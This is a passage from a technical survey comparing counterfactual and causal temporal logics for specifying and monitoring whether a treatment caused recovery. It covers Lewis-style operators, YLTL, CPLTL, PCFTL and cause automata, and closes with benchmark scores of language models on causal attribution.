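There isn't always a closest run, as an example with an elevator shows. The elevator has three floors, and on the actual run it moves up and down between the bottom and the middle forever. Suppose it had eventually only moved down. These runs all fit that description:

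- only down, from the start
- up, down, then only down
- up, down, up, down, then only down

Each run in the list keeps more of the actual moves than the one before it, and the list never ends, so no run is closest. Lewis therefore rejected the limit assumption that there is always a set of closest worlds, and used a threshold in his definition instead. φ □→ ψ is true if no run in the universe satisfies φ, or if some run τ₁ satisfies φ and every φ-run at least as close to the actual run as τ₁ also satisfies ψ. Every run on which the elevator eventually only moves down ends at the bottom, so "it would eventually have stayed on the bottom floor" is true.

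Under this threshold, if the elevator had eventually only moved down, it would have been on the middle floor at step 1, because all the runs that are close enough keep the first move up. The same argument works for every other odd step. These infinitely many conclusions are each true, but they can't all be true together, because an elevator that stops going up can't be on the middle floor at every odd step. This matters to an engineer who checks a long list of guarantees one at a time.

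The alternative is to choose a similarity relation that always has closest runs, as Coenen and colleagues did for temporal causes. Finkbeiner and Siber object that this makes too many runs count as closest. If an input occurs at every step of the actual run and we suppose that it eventually stops, then every run on which it stops, however early, counts as closest.

### Runs that can't be compared

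Lewis also assumed that for any two worlds, either one is closer or they are equally close. Runs often can't be compared this way. Suppose a patient in the drug system got neither compound and stayed ill, and we ask whether the patient would have recovered if somebody had given *t* or *s*. There are two closest runs, {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} … and {*s*} { } { } …, and they can't be compared because each makes a change that the other doesn't.

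Lewis's definition needs only one suitable threshold. The run with *t* is one for "the patient would have recovered", and the run with *s* is one for "the patient would have stayed ill", so both counterfactuals are true. Lewis defined "might" as the negation of "would not", so φ ◇→ ψ means ¬(φ □→ ¬ψ). It is therefore false that the patient might have recovered, even though it is true that the patient would have.

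The repaired operators, "Universal Would" and "Existential Might", avoid this. For each run that satisfies φ, Universal Would requires a threshold among the runs at least as close as that one, so a run where the consequent holds can't hide another where it fails. Under these operators, it is true that the patient who got neither compound might have recovered, but false that the patient would have. The repaired operators agree with Lewis's whenever all runs can be compared. From here on, □→ and ◇→ denote the repaired operators.

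With both operators, the hospital can also choose between two readings of the but-for test. In the open system, where an untreated patient may or may not recover, the weaker reading, ¬*t* ◇→ G¬*r*, is true and the stricter one, ¬*t* □→ G¬*r*, is false. Coenen and colleagues use the weaker reading.

A third kind of operator expresses minimal counterfactuals. φ □→ₘᵢₙ ψ is true only if φ □→ ψ is true and no weaker supposition would do in place of φ. With "the patient had neither compound" as φ and "the patient stayed ill" as ψ, the minimal counterfactual is false in the side-channel system, because withholding *s* alone would have been enough. The ordinary counterfactual is true there, which might seem to give the treatment some credit. In the either-way system the minimal counterfactual is true, because the patient recovers unless both compounds are missing.

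### Choosing the universe

If an agent treats every patient and the universe contains only that agent's runs, no run satisfies ¬*t*. Then ¬*t* □→ G¬*r* is vacuously true, even if the drug is useless. Adding ¬*t* ◇→ G¬*r* fixes this, because a "might" conditional is true only if some run satisfies ¬*t*. But the combined formula, like the HyperLTL one, is also false for an agent that always gives a working drug, so the universe should contain all the environment's runs, not just the agent's.

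The linked pair, where the treatment and the second compound come in one kit, needs a larger universe still. Neither system has a run with *t* and without *s*, so (*t* ∧ ¬*s*) □→ *r* is true by default in both. Finkbeiner and Siber show how to add the missing runs when they encode Halpern's definition of actual causation. Each variable *x* gets two switches. One, *i*ₓ, forces *x* away from its actual value, and the other, *c*ₓ, holds it there as a contingency. If *x* is actually 1 and its equation is *f*ₓ, the universe contains the runs that satisfy

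*x* ↔ ((*f*ₓ ∧ ¬*i*ₓ) ∨ *c*ₓ)

The similarity relation counts only the *i* switches, so a run can use any contingency without becoming more distant. In this universe, (*t* ∧ ¬*s*) □→ *r* is true in the linked drug system but false in the linked side-channel system, where switching off *s* leaves the patient ill unless *c*ᵣ holds *r* at 1.

The definition of the universe now includes the structural equations. The logic can express the distinction between the linked systems, but whoever writes the universe must already know which compound cures the patient. The encoding also includes the actual values of the variables, so patients with different values need different universes.

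If QPTL formulas define the universe and the similarity relation, an algorithm can decide whether a formula of this logic is true on a given run that ends in a loop, and whether any run in the universe satisfies the formula. The algorithm translates both problems into checking a HyperQPTL formula. Its running time is non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds it for all formulas. Finkbeiner and Siber suspect that a more efficient translation exists, and suggest fragments based on LTL for practical use.

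### Knowing the cause

The 2023 logic doesn't allow counterfactuals inside temporal operators. This is a problem for a clinic that sees a new patient at every step, with *r* at each step describing the patient from the step before. The clinic's condition is

G((*t* ∧ X *r*) → (¬*t* □→ X¬*r*))

or "whenever a treated patient recovers, that patient would have stayed ill without the treatment". Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, present a logic called YLTL (for "why LTL") in which temporal and counterfactual operators can be nested freely.

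YLTL also has a knowledge operator. K*ₐ* φ means that agent *a* knows φ, that is, φ is true on every run that has looked the same to *a* so far. Suppose a patient in the either-way system gets only the treatment and recovers. The treatment passes the but-for test, since the patient didn't have *s*. But a doctor who can see *t* and *r* but not *s* can't rule out that the patient had both compounds, in which case the treatment wasn't needed. So ¬*t* □→ G¬*r* is true for this patient, while K(¬*t* □→ G¬*r*) is false for the doctor. If the doctor can also see *s*, both formulas are true.

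The knowledge operator considers only runs of the given system, so the doctor in this example knows how the system works and lacks only the patient's data. To describe a doctor who doesn't know whether the drug works, we can combine the drug and recovery systems into one model with a hidden variable that records which one is real. The similarity relation must keep that variable fixed, because otherwise the closest untreated run could belong to the wrong system.

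Finkbeiner and Siber designed the logic to specify when a system is explainable. In their example, an applicant applies for a job in one of three fields, and the recruiter makes an offer only if the application matches a preference for field and gender. The applicant has to choose without knowing the preference. In one version of the system, the applicant sees the preference afterwards and so knows which application would have succeeded. In the other, the applicant knows only that some different application would have succeeded. Each agent can have its own similarity relation, so a specification can exclude explanations the applicant can't act on, such as "you would have got the job if you had been a man".

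Checking a YLTL formula on a finite system is decidable, because every formula translates into FO[<,E], the hyperlogic that can express a common deadline. The method has non-elementary complexity, with a tower of exponentials that grows as counterfactual and knowledge operators are nested more deeply. Checking formulas with only knowledge and temporal operators is already non-elementary in the worst case. YLTL allows nesting, but it can't express the ω-regular properties that are beyond LTL, and it has no minimal counterfactuals.

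A sufficient explanation may vary from run to run, and it may be impossible to list every candidate in advance. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, therefore add quantifiers over temporal causes. A hospital could use them to require that whenever a patient recovers, there is some condition *X* that the doctor knows to be the cause:

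G(*r* → ∃*X*. K(*X* causes *r*))

One of their examples is an auction in which the price falls at each step and the first bid wins. A bidder who bids at the third step loses to somebody who bid at the second. If all other bids are secret, the loser can't tell whether a bid at the second step would have been early enough. Publishing all the bids would answer this but would reveal who bid what, so the same language also has to express privacy requirements. Unrestricted quantifiers over sets of runs would make checking undecidable, but checking with these quantifiers is decidable because an effect on a given run has exactly one temporal cause once we fix which actions may change. A prototype handled systems with up to several thousand states.

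### Interventions with a date

If the universe contains only a system's own runs, a counterfactual based on similarity can make a symptom count as a cause. Suppose the treatment causes a harmless rash and, one step later, recovery, and nothing else causes either. On every run without the rash, the patient had no treatment and stayed ill. "Without the rash, the patient would have stayed ill" is therefore true, so the rash counts as a cause of the recovery. Finkbeiner and Siber mention this as a known defect of Lewis's theory of causation. An intervention avoids this defect because we can prevent the rash and still give the treatment.

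The two approaches agree if the similarity relation is designed to match a causal model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies an abstract definition of actual causation to Lewis-style structures. For a causal model without feedback, any such structure that matches the model's equations in the required sense makes the same counterfactual formulas true as the model does. The choice is therefore partly about whether to express causal knowledge as equations or as a similarity relation, and equations are often easier for an engineer to write down and test.

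CPLTL, the logic of Gladyshev and colleagues, uses equations. Its inputs are a causal model, the values of the background factors at every step, and starting values for the other variables. Each equation computes a variable's value at one step from the values at the step before, so these inputs determine a single run. The new operator is

[*Y*(*n*) ← *y*] ψ

To evaluate the counterfactual formula, we set *Y* to *y* at step *n*, recompute the run from there, and check whether the new run satisfies ψ, an LTL formula that may include past operators. The brackets can contain several interventions at different steps, but ψ can't contain any.

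In CPLTL, every effect takes time, so variables can depend on each other in a loop. Suppose a nurse gives a dose exactly when the patient had a fever at the previous step, and the patient has a fever exactly when there was no dose at the previous step. Without time, these equations would be *dose* = *fever* and *fever* = ¬*dose*, which have no solution. In CPLTL, they produce a four-step cycle. If the patient starts with a fever and no dose, the fever lasts through step 1 and is gone at step 2. Cancelling the dose at step 1 delays the recovery until step 3. A variable can also depend on its own earlier value, which allows a patient who gets well to stay well.

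An intervention lasts for one step, after which the usual equation applies again. If the doctor treats anyone who is still ill, withholding the drug at step 0 means the doctor gives it at step 1, and the patient still eventually recovers. The formula [*t*(0) ← 0] G¬*r* is then false even though only the drug can cure the illness. A CPLTL formula can list only finitely many interventions, so it can't directly express withholding the drug at every step. However, one can add a variable that blocks treatment while it is on and keeps its value from step to step, so that a single intervention blocks treatment permanently.

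### One formula, seven systems

The hospital's goal might seem to require just two counterfactuals: no cure if the doctor withholds *t*, and a cure if somebody blocks *s*. In CPLTL, that is

*t* ∧ F *r* ∧ [*t* ← 0] G¬*r* ∧ [*s* ← 0] F *r*

Each intervention happens at the step when the patient would get the compound, and the formula leaves out the step numbers. The linked kits now deliver *s* one step after *t*, and the backup system needs extra steps so that *h*ₛ, "the second compound clears the illness", can respond to *h*ₜ, "the treatment clears the illness". Equations with longer delays are allowed, since Gladyshev and colleagues prove that a model with one-step delays can always reproduce them. Suppose that the delays in the backup system make both routes to recovery equally fast. For a patient who gets both compounds, the results are:

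| System | *r* had the doctor withheld *t* | *r* had somebody blocked *s* | Formula | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0 | 1 | true | yes |
| Recovery | 1 | 1 | false | no |
| Side-channel | 1 | 0 | false | no |
| Either-way | 1 | 1 | false | no |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | false | yes |
| Linked drug | 0 | 1 | true | yes |
| Linked side-channel | 0 | 0 | false | no |

The formula separates the linked pair, which no hyperproperty can do. It wrongly rejects only the backup system, because the second compound would have taken over. The but-for test rejects that system for the same reason.

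Rewriting the formula won't distinguish the either-way system from the backup system if it still mentions only *t*, *s* and *r*. Any such formula has the same truth value in both, because the systems are equivalent, in Gladyshev and colleagues' terms, for anyone who can observe and change only those three variables.

The formula has to refer to *h*ₛ. If we replace [*t* ← 0] G¬*r* with

[*t* ← 0, *h*ₛ ← 0] G¬*r*

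the formula accepts the backup system. The added intervention is a contingency in Halpern's sense, but here the author of the formula had to know which variable to hold. CPLTL can't quantify over contingencies, so a formula meant to find the right one has to list the possibilities. With *k* variables that one might hold at a given step, there are 2ᵏ combinations.

If the treatment worked faster than the backup, specifying the effect more precisely, such as "well at step 2", would make the contingency unnecessary, as it did for the arbiter. But that formula would also accept a treatment that only speeds up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which may not be what the hospital means by a cure.

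### The price of checking an intervention

Gladyshev and colleagues prove that checking a CPLTL formula takes polynomial time. The algorithm computes the run after each intervention until it starts to repeat, then checks the temporal formula on the resulting loop. Comparing this bound with the much higher ones for the Lewis-style logics is misleading, because CPLTL checks one run with known background factors, and the proof measures the model's size with every equation written out as a full table over all the variables. With 30 binary variables, each table has more than a billion rows.

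Engineers would write an equation such as *r* = *t* ∨ *s* using only the variables it needs, and checking is probably much harder in that case. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) shows that temporal causal models can simulate linear bounded automata, which are computers whose memory is limited in proportion to the length of their input. Each variable in the construction depends on at most four variables, including itself, so the equations stay short even when the automaton runs for an exponentially long time. Deciding whether such an automaton accepts its input is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. CPLTL checking with short equations is therefore at least as hard. If the model may have infinitely many variables, it can simulate any computer, and no algorithm can decide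 in general whether *r* ever occurs.

The 2026 paper also allows equations with several possible results, so a model produces a tree of runs. For *X* to be a cause, some change to *X* must prevent the effect on every branch. In the open system, an untreated patient recovers on one branch, so the treatment isn't a cause under this definition. This is the stricter reading of the but-for test, and it corresponds to "would" in the logic with counterfactual QPTL operators.

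### Probabilities and policies

None of these logics can express that an untreated patient would *probably* have stayed ill. PCFTL, the logic of Kazemi and Paoletti, can. It describes a Markov decision process, and its main operator is

I@*n*. P≥*p*(φ)

Given an observed path, this formula is true if φ would have had probability at least *p* had we made the change I *n* steps before the end of the path and kept it in place. The change is normally a switch to another policy. If *n* = 0, the formula concerns what will happen if we switch now. If there is also no change, it is an ordinary statement about probability. φ can use temporal operators with time limits, such as F[0,10] for "within ten steps".

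Suppose we have observed a treated patient who is well one step later, and let I replace the doctor's policy with one that gives *s* as before but withholds *t*. The but-for half of the hospital's goal becomes

I@1. P≤0.05(F[0,1] *r*)

or "without the treatment, the chance of recovery would have been at most 5%". A related operator takes the difference between two such probabilities, which measures how much the treatment helped this patient.

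The logic can also describe what would happen after the observed path ends if the past had been different. A robot may avoid every obstacle on the observed path, and another policy might have avoided them too but left the robot in a safer place. Two treatments may both leave a patient well at the end of the record but lead to different risks of relapse. To simulate these cases, the method uses chance factors that fit the observations for as long as the observed path lasts, then draws new ones for later steps.

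To check a formula, Kazemi and Paoletti sample counterfactual paths until a statistical test can determine whether the probability is above the threshold. They first tried this on a 4 × 4 grid, where an agent has ten steps to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. A safer policy would have raised the probability of success on the observed paths, and would have raised it more if used from the start than if introduced one step later.

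They then used four tasks on 6 × 6 grids, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The policy in use had trained for 10 million steps, and the alternative for only 200. The test found that in every task the first policy succeeded at least 90% of the time and the alternative would have fallen short of 90%, whether it took over at the start or ten steps in. Each verdict needed at most 125 samples, so the procedure is fast. But an almost untrained policy would fail under any reasonable causal model, so the experiment is a weak test of the counterfactual part. The settings also allowed up to a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a policy that was clearly below the threshold, which is too high for a hospital.

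The verdicts depend on the Gumbel-max model, which the data can't confirm. The later bounds of Lally and colleagues suggest a more cautious evaluation that accepts such a formula if it holds under every compatible causal model, rejects it if it holds under none, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The formula would be undecided for the treated patient whose recovery depended on a hidden coin. Switching policies also can't hold *h*ₛ fixed, so the formula above is wrong about the backup system in the same way as CPLTL's.

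*The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2009) takes an older approach that avoids counterfactuals. It describes causes and effects in PCTL, a temporal logic for stating how probable an event is. Kazemi and Paoletti explain that such work starts from the principle that a cause raises the probability of its effect. One can test for this without a causal model, but the test fails for the linked side-channel system, where patients who get *t* recover more often only because they also get *s*. It also fails when the doctor treats only patients who are about to recover.

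### The logics compared

| Logic | New operator | Inputs | Checking | Can it separate the linked pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPTL with counterfactuals | φ □→ ψ, φ ◇→ ψ and minimal versions | run, universe, similarity relation | decidable, non-elementary method | if the universe includes runs with *s* blocked |
| YLTL | □→ and ◇→, nested with temporal operators and K*ₐ* | system, each agent's observations and similarity relation | decidable, non-elementary method | if the system includes runs with *s* blocked |
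| CPLTL | [*Y*(*n*) ← *y*] ψ | equations, background factors over time, starting values | polynomial in the size of full tables | yes |
| PCFTL | I@*n*. P≥*p*(φ) | Markov decision process, policy, observed path, Gumbel-max model | sampling, with a chance of error | if some action gives *t* without *s* |
| PCTL with probability raising | none | probabilities of the system's runs | ordinary PCTL checking | no |

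CPLTL is the most direct choice for a hospital that knows its equations. The Lewis-style logics are more useful when the condition must cover all runs of a system, or when it matters who knows the cause. PCFTL suits environments with chance, as long as its users accept the extra assumption about how chance works.

### Properties that counterfactuals can't define

Even a language with interventions can't express every causal fact. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2026) studies models whose laws allow several outcomes without giving them probabilities. For example, a law might specify that a cannonball fired at a certain angle will land within a certain range. The basic language is close to Halpern's and includes statements such as "if we set these variables to these values, ψ would hold".

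This language can't define direct causation, because no formula in it is true in exactly those models where one given variable directly causes another. Under deterministic laws, a variable's direct causes are the inputs that make a difference in its equation. Under indeterministic laws, several notions that coincide in the deterministic case are no longer equivalent, including being a direct cause and being a parent in the causal graph. When outcomes depend on chance, a hospital that wants the treatment to act directly on the illness may therefore be unable to express this in the formula, and would have to state it as a condition on the causal model itself.

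Determinism is also undefinable if the description of a model's variables doesn't fix in advance which of them have a causal law. Barbero finds three ways to make it definable again. The first is to consider only models in which the actual state is known, so uncertainty about the state seems to be part of the difficulty. The other two extend the language, one by allowing a counterfactual in the consequent of another ("if we did this, then if we did that, …") and the other by adding an operator for learning new information.

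CPLTL's equations are deterministic, so these limits don't apply to it as it stands. They become relevant for the 2026 extension by Gladyshev and colleagues, whose equations can have several results. Barbero's language has no temporal operators, though, and dated interventions might distinguish models that undated interventions can't.

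## Turning a causal condition back into a condition on the run

A formalism can separate the linked pair only if it uses something besides the run, such as the equations or a universe that contains runs with *s* blocked. An engineer might reply that a trace logic would still be enough in practice. A hospital that knows the equations can work out the right verdict for every run in advance and store the verdicts in an ordinary automaton. A hospital that doesn't know them can record more, until the record shows which compound produced the cure.

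For a known system with finitely many states and a complete record, the engineer is right, and there is a standard way to build the automaton.

### Removing the second run

The but-for formula for one patient's run τ requires a counterpart τ′ with the same *s*, in which the patient had no treatment and stayed ill. To get a condition on τ alone, we have to remove τ′. HyperLTL model checking does this by restricting τ′ to runs of the system and then hiding it, which is called projection. The resulting automaton reads only τ. The model checker *OmegaHyper* (2026) removes every quantifier this way.

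In the drug system, the patient stays ill on both untreated runs, so every treated patient has a counterpart whatever *s* was. In the recovery system nobody stays ill, and no patient has one. In the side-channel system, the only ill patient without *t* is the one who got neither compound, so τ has a counterpart only if *s* is absent from it too. If *t* and *s* can occur only at the first step, the three automata are equivalent to these formulas:

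| System | Condition on the run | Verdict on the shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | *t* ∧ F *r* | yes |
| Recovery | false | no |
| Side-channel | *t* ∧ ¬*s* ∧ F *r* | no |

One causal question has turned into three LTL formulas, and each gives the right verdict in the system it came from. (No run of the side-channel system satisfies the last formula, since nobody there recovers without *s*.)

The stricter test requires the patient to stay ill in every untreated counterpart τ′, so that without treatment they would *certainly* have stayed ill. Projection can only express "some", so we first build an automaton for "some untreated counterpart recovers" and then complement it to get an automaton that accepts exactly the runs the first one rejects. As in model checking, complementation is the step that takes the most computation.

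A monitor or a reward machine must be in a definite state at every moment, but the automaton produced by projection guesses τ′ as it goes along. We can remove the guessing by tracking all the possible guesses at once. On finite runs this turns *n* states into at most 2ⁿ, and infinite runs can require somewhat more. The drug system needs only a handful of states, such as "not yet treated", "treated and still ill" and "cured".

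The engineer must know the causal model, though, and not just the list of runs. The linked systems have the same runs, so these steps produce the same automaton for both. To get different automata, the engineer has to add the runs with *s* blocked, which come from the equations, and require that the patient also recover on those. The automaton for the linked drug system then accepts the treated patient, while the one for the linked side-channel system rejects a treated patient with an identical record.

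### Finding the cause automatically

The same operations can also find a cause when none has been proposed. In the 2024 algorithm of Finkbeiner and colleagues, a temporal cause is the largest set of runs that is closed under moving nearer to the actual run and in which every run has the effect. An input sequence therefore belongs to the cause if the effect occurs on every run at least as near to the actual run as that sequence is.

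Take a patient in the either-way system who got only the treatment and recovered. There are four combinations of inputs to consider:

| Inputs | Changes from the actual run | Patient well? | Run at least as near where the patient is ill | In the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | none | yes | none | yes |
| *t* and *s* | add *s* | yes | none | yes |
| neither | remove *t* | no | this run | no |
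| *s* | remove *t*, add *s* | yes | the run with neither | no |

The cause contains the two sequences with *t*, so the cause is *t*. The run with *s* alone is excluded, even though the patient recovers in it, because there is a nearer run in which the patient does not recover. For a patient who got both compounds, the run with neither is the farthest of the four, so only that run is excluded and the cause is "*t* or *s*".

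To compute this, the algorithm starts with what lies outside the cause. It builds an automaton that reads the actual run and two others, and accepts them if the second run is nearer to the actual run than the third and lacks the effect. It then restricts the second run to runs of the system and projects it away. Complementing the result leaves the pairs of an actual run and an input sequence that have no system run between them that lacks the effect. Finally, the algorithm fixes the actual run, which leaves an automaton that reads a single input sequence.

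Without that last step, the automaton compares *any* actual run with any input sequence. One more projection and complement give the set of all runs on which *t* is the cause of recovery. So if the system is known and finite, and a finite automaton can check the similarity relation, the trace property the hospital wants is ω-regular and a computer can construct it.

The weakest sufficient condition of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe takes much less work because it needs no similarity relation and no complementation after the projection, but it is the same for every run that has the effect. An answer that depends on what happened to a particular patient requires the extra complementation.

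### Sizes and times

Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented their algorithm in a tool called CORP and tested it on arbiters whose users all request access at every step. With the similarity relation that simply compares sets of input changes, some of the results were:

| Arbiter | States | Effect | Time (s) | States in cause automaton | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious, 4 users | 4 | F grant₀ | 0.11 | 1 | no constraint |
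| Full, 2 users | 4 | G F grant₀ | 0.11 | 4 | G F req₀ |
| Full, 3 users | 11 | G F grant₀ | 0.16 | 24 | G F req₀ |
| Full, 4 users | 46 | F grant₀ | 0.11 | 2 | F req₀ |
| Full, 4 users | 46 | G F grant₀ | 33.22 | 214 | G F req₀ |

All three four-user problems in the table hit the 60-second limit under an older similarity relation, which has extra clauses to guarantee that closest runs exist. The 214-state automaton expresses the same condition as the 4-state one, that user 0 requests access infinitely often, so much of its size is unnecessary and better minimisation might remove it.

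CORP was also tested on circuits that a neural network had designed incorrectly. A model checker supplied a run that violated the specification, and CORP computed which inputs had caused the violation. The cause automata had between 2 and 60 states. In one case, the cause consisted of four input values spread over the first three steps, and changing any one of them would have avoided the violation. CORP can also check a proposed cause quickly by computing the correct one and comparing the two. On one arbiter, this took 0.11 seconds, compared with 22.84 seconds for CATS, which encodes the definition of a cause as a hyperproperty.

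These systems are small. In a separate test on random systems of up to 1,000 states, the number of states hardly affected CORP's running time, but the effect in that test was a single event at a fixed step.

Carelli and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a cause automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the effect. For each *n*, they construct an effect that an automaton with roughly *n* states can check. The system may output anything. The effect concerns runs whose output repeats one string of *n* bits forever, and it requires only that this string also appear somewhere in the inputs, in a block that starts at a multiple of *n*. The cause requires the effect on every run that is near enough, and together those runs repeat every possible string, so the inputs must contain all 2ⁿ strings. An automaton that checks this step by step has to remember which strings it has seen. For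 *n* = 5, there are 32 strings and more than four billion sets of them. The growth is still doubly exponential if the automaton is allowed to guess.

The cause automaton can also double in size with each state added to the system, even if the effect is as simple as "something bad never happens". Carelli and colleagues note that this growth may matter more in practice, because systems are usually much larger than the effects engineers ask about. Both bounds are on the size of the automaton itself, so no algorithm can avoid the growth, and a short causal formula can stand for a condition on the run that is too large to write down.

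### When a monitor can answer

A monitor has to give its verdict after finitely many steps, so it matters what type of property the cause is. "The patient eventually gets well" is a guarantee property, meaning that if it is true, some finite beginning of the run already settles it. Carelli and colleagues use topology to prove that a guarantee effect always has a guarantee cause. Suppose the patient eventually recovers on every run that is near enough. These runs have only finitely many ways to continue at each step, so there must be one deadline by which the patient has recovered on all of them. After reading the inputs up to that deadline, we know the sequence belongs to the cause.

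The same closure holds for safety effects and for recurrence effects, such as "grants occur infinitely often". It fails for two other classes. Suppose the input *a* occurs at every step, and the effect is that *a* either never stops or comes back after a gap. A monitor for this effect might have to change its provisional verdict twice, to "no" at the first gap and to "yes" when *a* returns, after which the verdict is final. The cause is that *a* occurs infinitely often. If *a* stops for good at any point, there is a nearer run where *a* occurs at every step until then and never again, and the effect fails on that run. But a monitor for "infinitely often" may have to keep changing its verdict forever, so there is no natural moment to give a reward that depends on such a cause.

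### The wrong model

CORP's results also show that a correct algorithm can give the wrong cause if it uses the wrong model. In both the spurious and the full arbiter, the users make the same requests and user 0 gets a grant. In the full arbiter, the cause of the grant is "user 0 eventually makes a request", but in the spurious one nothing causes the grant. A monitor built from the full arbiter's model will therefore get the wrong cause every time if it is attached to a spurious arbiter.

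The hospital would make the same mistake if it built its automaton from the drug system but the illness passed by itself. Again, the hospital could not detect the mistake from the records of treated patients.

An untreated patient who gets well would be a sign that the model is wrong, since no run of the drug system includes such a recovery. It would therefore make sense for the monitor to check each run against the model as well, and to raise an alarm when a run doesn't fit. This catches the error only if somebody goes untreated, so an agent that treats everybody never triggers the alarm. For the linked pair, the check can never catch the error, because every run of one system is also a run of the other.

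*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) shows that some conditions cannot be monitored from observed runs alone but can be monitored with a model of which runs the system can produce. The closed but-for formula, about all patients, is one such condition. However many patients a monitor has observed, a missing counterpart may still turn up, and a patient who is still ill may yet recover. A monitor that has a list of the drug system's four possible runs can give an answer before the first patient arrives, but the answer's reliability depends on that list being correct and complete.

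Without a model, one can still compare patients. Finkbeiner describes monitors for formulas with only universal quantifiers, which store every run so far and compare each new run with all of them. Such a monitor could raise an alarm when a treated and an untreated patient with the same *s* both recover. That would expose the recovery system fairly quickly. But the monitor tests the hospital's whole archive, and it gives no verdict on a patient who has no match.

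Even the right model isn't enough if the run leaves out something the verdict depends on. In the clinic with mild and severe cases, if nobody records severity, a treated patient who recovers has the run {*t*} {*r*} {*r*} … whether the case was mild or severe. The hospital may know every equation, but no automaton can give the right verdict for both kinds of patient unless the run records more.

### Following the treatment

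Engineers have several ways to add detail to a record. Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and anything a program computes from that data. Provenance systems store the database entries that each query result came from. Special timestamps in a computer network can show which messages came early enough to have influenced a later one. Doctors can similarly attach a radioactive label to a drug and track where it goes.

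On one philosophical theory of causation, records like these would be what the hospital needs. Wesley Salmon held that causes act through processes that can carry a mark. If we put a red filter in a beam of light, the light stays red from there on. If we hold red glass against a wall where a moving spot of light passes, the spot is red only for that moment. Salmon therefore counts the beam, but not the moving spot, as a causal process. Phil Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities such as energy and momentum, and held that two objects interact causally when they exchange such a quantity. On either account, whether *t* caused *r* depends on what actually travelled from one to the other. A detailed enough run would contain the answer, and we wouldn't need to consider other possible runs, although Salmon's requirement that a process "can" carry a mark already depends partly on what would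 happen in them.

Tracking does help in the backup system, where a label on each compound would show that the treatment reached the illness and cleared it before the second compound did anything. The but-for test gets this case wrong, and Halpern's definition gets it right only by holding *h*ₛ fixed. Process theories get it right without any special device, which is a large part of their appeal. Tracking could also help with the linked kit. If it showed that *s* never reached a patient's diseased tissue, the hospital could be fairly confident that *s* didn't cure that patient by acting there.

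But suppose both compounds reach the tissue and bind to something in it. Both then exchange energy with the patient's cells, even though one of them is inert. Similarly, a cue ball can carry chalk from the cue to the ball it sinks, but the chalk doesn't make the ball go in. To find out which of two transmitted things mattered, we have to ask what would have happened with only one of them.

### Causes that transmit nothing

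Other causes don't transmit anything. If a pharmacist forgets to send up an antibiotic and the patient dies, nothing that could carry a label travels from the pharmacist to the patient. The absence is easy to record as *t* = 0, but the record would also have to include everyone else who failed to bring the antibiotic, such as the hospital's gardener, and no recorded transmission would link any of these absences to the death. The proof that no trace property captures causation used a cause of this kind, the absence of an input.

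Dowe answers that omissions aren't genuine causes. He calls them "quasi-causes" and explains them with the counterfactual that if the pharmacist had sent the antibiotic, a genuine causal process would have prevented the death. The label makes no difference to a specification, because the hospital wants to know about the pharmacist's omission either way, and the process theory can only account for it by considering what would have happened otherwise.

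It would be possible to shrug this off if hospitals cared only about treatments that somebody gave. However, some treatments work by double prevention, which means that they stop something that would have stopped the recovery. Certain bacteria make an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic amoxicillin, so doctors combine amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, which disables the enzyme. Imagine a patient who is already taking amoxicillin, and let *t* be the addition of clavulanic acid. If *d* means that the enzyme destroys the antibiotic, the equations are

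*d* = ¬*t*, *r* = ¬*d*

Substituting gives *r* = *t*, which describes the drug system. The treatment cured the patient by any counterfactual test. Yet a label on the clavulanic acid would follow it only as far as the enzyme, while the amoxicillin went on to kill the bacteria. A rule that credits whatever reached the bacteria would therefore credit only the amoxicillin.

A defender of tracking could handle the patient just described by adding another rule, that disabling the enzyme also counts. But clavulanic acid also binds to the enzyme in a patient who has too little of it to matter and would have recovered on amoxicillin alone. The record contains the same kind of event for both patients. How much enzyme is "too little" depends on what it would have done to the antibiotic, so the rule needs an equation for that effect.

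Software has an exact counterpart, and here the records can be identical. Compare two programs:

- `r := 1; if not t then r := 0`
- `r := 1`

When *t* = 1, the first program skips its second assignment. In both programs *r* gets its value from the constant 1, so a tracker that follows data from variable to variable records no flow from *t* to *r*. The two programs therefore produce the same run with the same labels, even though *r* equals *t* in the first program and is 1 regardless of *t* in the second. They differ in the same way as the drug and recovery systems, and adding this kind of tracking doesn't distinguish them.

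Security engineers call this problem implicit flow. They usually fix it by labelling every variable that the program might have assigned in a branch that depends on *t*, even if it didn't take that branch. The tracker then has to read code that never ran, so it uses a model of the program as well as the run. It also labels some variables whose values don't depend on *t*, such as `r` in `if t then r := 1 else r := 1`.

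### Who assigns the label

The engineer could instead add the label the hospital actually wants, "cured by *t*", but someone would have to answer the causal question to assign it. A labeller who sees only the run has the same problem as any other test of the run. The labeller can get it right if they also see the equations and reason correctly from them.

A language model is an obvious candidate for the job. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such models attribute causes when they have all the information they need. Each of its 1,500 problems describes a deterministic machine in full and gives a run of 3 to 15 steps. The machines are arbiters, load balancers and players of the board game Chomp, with 7 to 69 states. One task is to simulate the machine on given inputs. The other is to name the smallest set of inputs that were necessary for an observed output,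 and the prompt states the counterfactual test to apply. CORP supplies the correct answers.

One illustration is a program that handles proposed changes to code. On the first day the change proceeds because the tests pass and a reviewer approves, both of which were necessary. On the second day the tests fail, nobody approves, and the program outputs "hold". Neither input mattered, because by then it would have done so whatever happened. The right answer for that step is "no constraints", as it would be in the recovery system.

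The percentages of steps that each model got right were:

| Model | Simulation | Causes, all steps | Causes, steps where some input mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.6 | 21.2 | 32.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7 | 4.0 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.3 | 6.3 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6 | 3.7 | 24.4 |
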